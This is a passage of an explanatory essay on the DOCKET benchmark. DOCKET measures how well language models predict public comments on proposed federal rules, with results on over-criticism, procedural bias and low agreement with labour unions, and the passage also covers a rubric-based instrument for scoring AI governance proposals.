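Most of these links seem to be sound. People checked 50 labels from each of 11 stages of the work and agreed with 95% of them. In a 2017 rulemaking on internet regulation, the Federal Communications Commission cited individual comments by number, which provided about 1,200 known links to test the method against, and it recovered 88% of them. But the total of 42.3 million comments includes 30.6 million sent to that commission, and the researchers haven't yet matched most of those to provisions. They also couldn't extract usable text from about 29% of the comments on regulations.gov,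 in many cases because the comment was only an attachment, though an agency would still have to read these comments.

Spangher and colleagues found signs that comments change rules. When an agency added a provision to a final rule, 26% of the comments linked to it contained wording that the agency had apparently adopted, compared with 11% for provisions that it modified. These numbers may overstate commenters' influence, because the method relies on resemblance between comments and the final text, and an agency may have had the same idea independently.

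The method also leaves out arguments about an agency's reasons, such as a claim that a proposal rests on a faulty study. Many comments make such arguments, and an agency can lose in court because it didn't answer one.

### Criticising everything

For the benchmark, Spangher and colleagues chose 558 dockets, which are agencies' public files on individual rulemakings. Each proposal had 5 to 100 provisions and at least three claims that matched them. The researchers asked five language models how each rule should change, then compared the answers with 43,371 claims people had made.

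Researchers measured precision and recall for the provisions the models commented on and for the claims, way of arguing and writing style in their comments. For provisions, precision is the share of those a model commented on that people also addressed, and recall is the share of those people commented on that the model also addressed.

Suppose a proposal has ten provisions and people commented on five of them. The table compares three ways of choosing what to criticise.

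| Approach | Provisions chosen | Also chosen by people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticise everything | 10 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Choose nine at random | 9 | 4.5 on average | 50% | 90% |
| Choose the five that look most troublesome | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% |

A critic that comments on every provision gets perfect recall even if it reads none of them. Its 50% precision is also uninformative, because it equals the share of provisions that drew public comments. Only the third critic showed any ability to identify which provisions were problematic.

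In the benchmark, people commented on an average of 46% of a proposal's provisions and the models on 78% to 99%. These are the results for the five models, along with two attempts to improve GPT-5:

| Model | Provision precision | Provision recall | Claim precision | Claim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 92% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 91% | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 95% | 18.1% | 37.8% |
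| GPT-5, seven personas | 50% | 99% | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5, retrieved evidence | 69% | 82% | 24.7% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 81% | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 90% | 22.1% | 35.1% |

GPT-5's scores of 47% and 95% are almost exactly what it would have got by choosing 95% of the provisions at random. Llama 3.3 70B was more selective. Its scores are hard to reconcile with the statement that every model covered at least 78% of the provisions, although averages over many dockets need not be exactly consistent with each other.

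Indiscriminate criticism is a problem for drafters mainly because it takes time to sort through. People's comments concentrate on a few provisions, so the agency can see which parts of the rule will cause problems. An official who gets one plausible objection to each of 40 provisions still has to work out which objections matter.

In the persona version, GPT-5 answered seven times, each time as a different kind of commenter, such as a labour union or a company, and the researchers pooled the answers. Claim recall rose from 37.8% to 60.4%, mostly because the model wrote several times as many claims. The pooled answers could still be useful before publication, when the agency has no comments. If the seven personas produced 200 claims, about 40 would match something people later said, but an official would have to read all 200 without knowing which 40 they were.

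For the evidence version, the researchers gave GPT-5 facts, studies and legal citations taken from comments on other rules. Precision improved for both provisions and claims, which Spangher and colleagues take as a sign that the models lack information more than instructions. That is plausible, but claim recall fell to 28.6%, so the evidence may also have narrowed the range of issues the model raised.

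The models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 ran with little time to reason. Newer models might well do better. The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement of whether two claims make the same point. Its judgements agreed with a person's on 87% of 52 pairs.

### Polite, procedural objections

The models' comments resembled people's in style but differed in what they recommended. Depending on the model, 65% to 80% of its stylistic habits, such as citing market trends, also appeared in people's comments on the same proposal. GPT-5-mini recommended modifying the rule in 86% of its claims, compared with 44% for people, and opposed the proposal outright in about 5%, compared with 30% for people. An agency that tested a proposal on this model could easily conclude that the public wanted some adjustments, then publish it and face more opposition than it expected.

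About 60% of GPT-5-mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's. Fewer than 1% of its claims drew on experience, compared with 6% of people's. A nurse can report that the protective gown in a proposed standard tears when she lifts a patient. A model has no such experience, and if it were playing a nurse it could invent some, which would be worse than leaving it out.

Spangher and colleagues also measured whose side the models took. When a model and a person addressed the same point, a judging model decided whether they agreed or disagreed, and

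agreement = pairs that agree / (pairs that agree + pairs that disagree)

GPT-4o-mini agreed with 68% of claims by government bodies and 38% of those by labour unions. GPT-5's agreement was more even, at 68% for industry and 61% for unions. Other people also tended to disagree with unions, so some of the gap reflects how unpopular the unions' positions were. But three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Telling the GPT models to write as a union changed their agreement with unions by only a few percentage points. The same instruction changed the Llama models' agreement by 10 to 18 points, but the smaller Llama model agreed with unions less, not more.

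A model that summarises comments might have the same bias. For example, it might turn a union's account of injuries into a request for clearer procedures. The summary would then include the comment but omit its main point. DOCKET didn't test summaries, so it isn't evidence that this happens, but the possibility is a reason to include comments from unions and individuals in Ascher's tests.

### Scoring a proposal from several viewpoints

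*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores proposals for governing AI against five policy goals, rather than asking a model to speak for different groups. The goals are safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each has a scoring guide based on expert advice and computer analysis of policy texts. A legislator can see from the scores whether a bill emphasises, say, consumer protection or export controls.

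The scores measure emphasis, not whether a policy would work or be desirable. A bill could score highly on safety by devoting many pages to it, even if none of its requirements would prevent an accident. The five chosen goals also don't clearly cover some subjects of bills, such as the water that data centres use.

Carvão and colleagues trained a model on their rubrics, used it as a benchmark for commercial language models, and concluded that the commercial models "flatten" the policies they score. They also object that commercial models' scores change with the prompt and the model, and that the values behind those scores are rarely visible. Their own model has an advantage here because users can inspect its rubrics and weights and disagree with them. But the researchers acknowledge that every such framework builds in value judgements, so their calibrated scores offer a consistent reading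 of a proposal but can't show whether a commercial model's scores are right.

### People who never comment

DOCKET's answer key has a similar limit. It measures how well a model predicts what human commenters said, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the commenters were right. If a model noticed a fatal flaw that every commenter had missed, the benchmark would count it as an error. More than half of the models' claims addressed a subject that commenters had raised but made a point that none of them had made. Some of those points may have been valuable and others padding, but the scores don't show which.

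The benchmark also contains nothing from people who didn't comment. A trade association has staff who watch for new proposals, but a warehouse worker on night shifts may never learn that one exists. Someone who will start a business next year has no reason to comment yet. The benchmark also omits proposals that hardly anyone commented on, because a docket needed at least three matched claims to be included. Those may be the proposals for which outside criticism would be most useful to an agency.

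Researchers could partly test machine feedback on proposed rules by using faults that came to light later. They could give a model proposals whose final rules a court struck down, or an agency had to correct, after the model's training ended, and count how often the model pointed out the fault. They would also need to count its false alarms on rules that held up, because otherwise a model that criticised everything would score best.

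That would test whether a model can find flaws, but not whether it can represent people who don't comment. In the persona results, models predicted unions' arguments poorly even though unions have published many of them, and a model has even less to go on for groups that have published almost nothing. A model may be more useful for reaching these groups. Skerry notes that supporters of AI in rulemaking suggest using it to explain draft rules and the information that agencies need from the public. An agency could send warehouse workers a one-page explanation of the provisions that affect them and ask what would go wrong. An official would have to check that page against the proposal, which is far less work than checking a summary of 100,000 comments.
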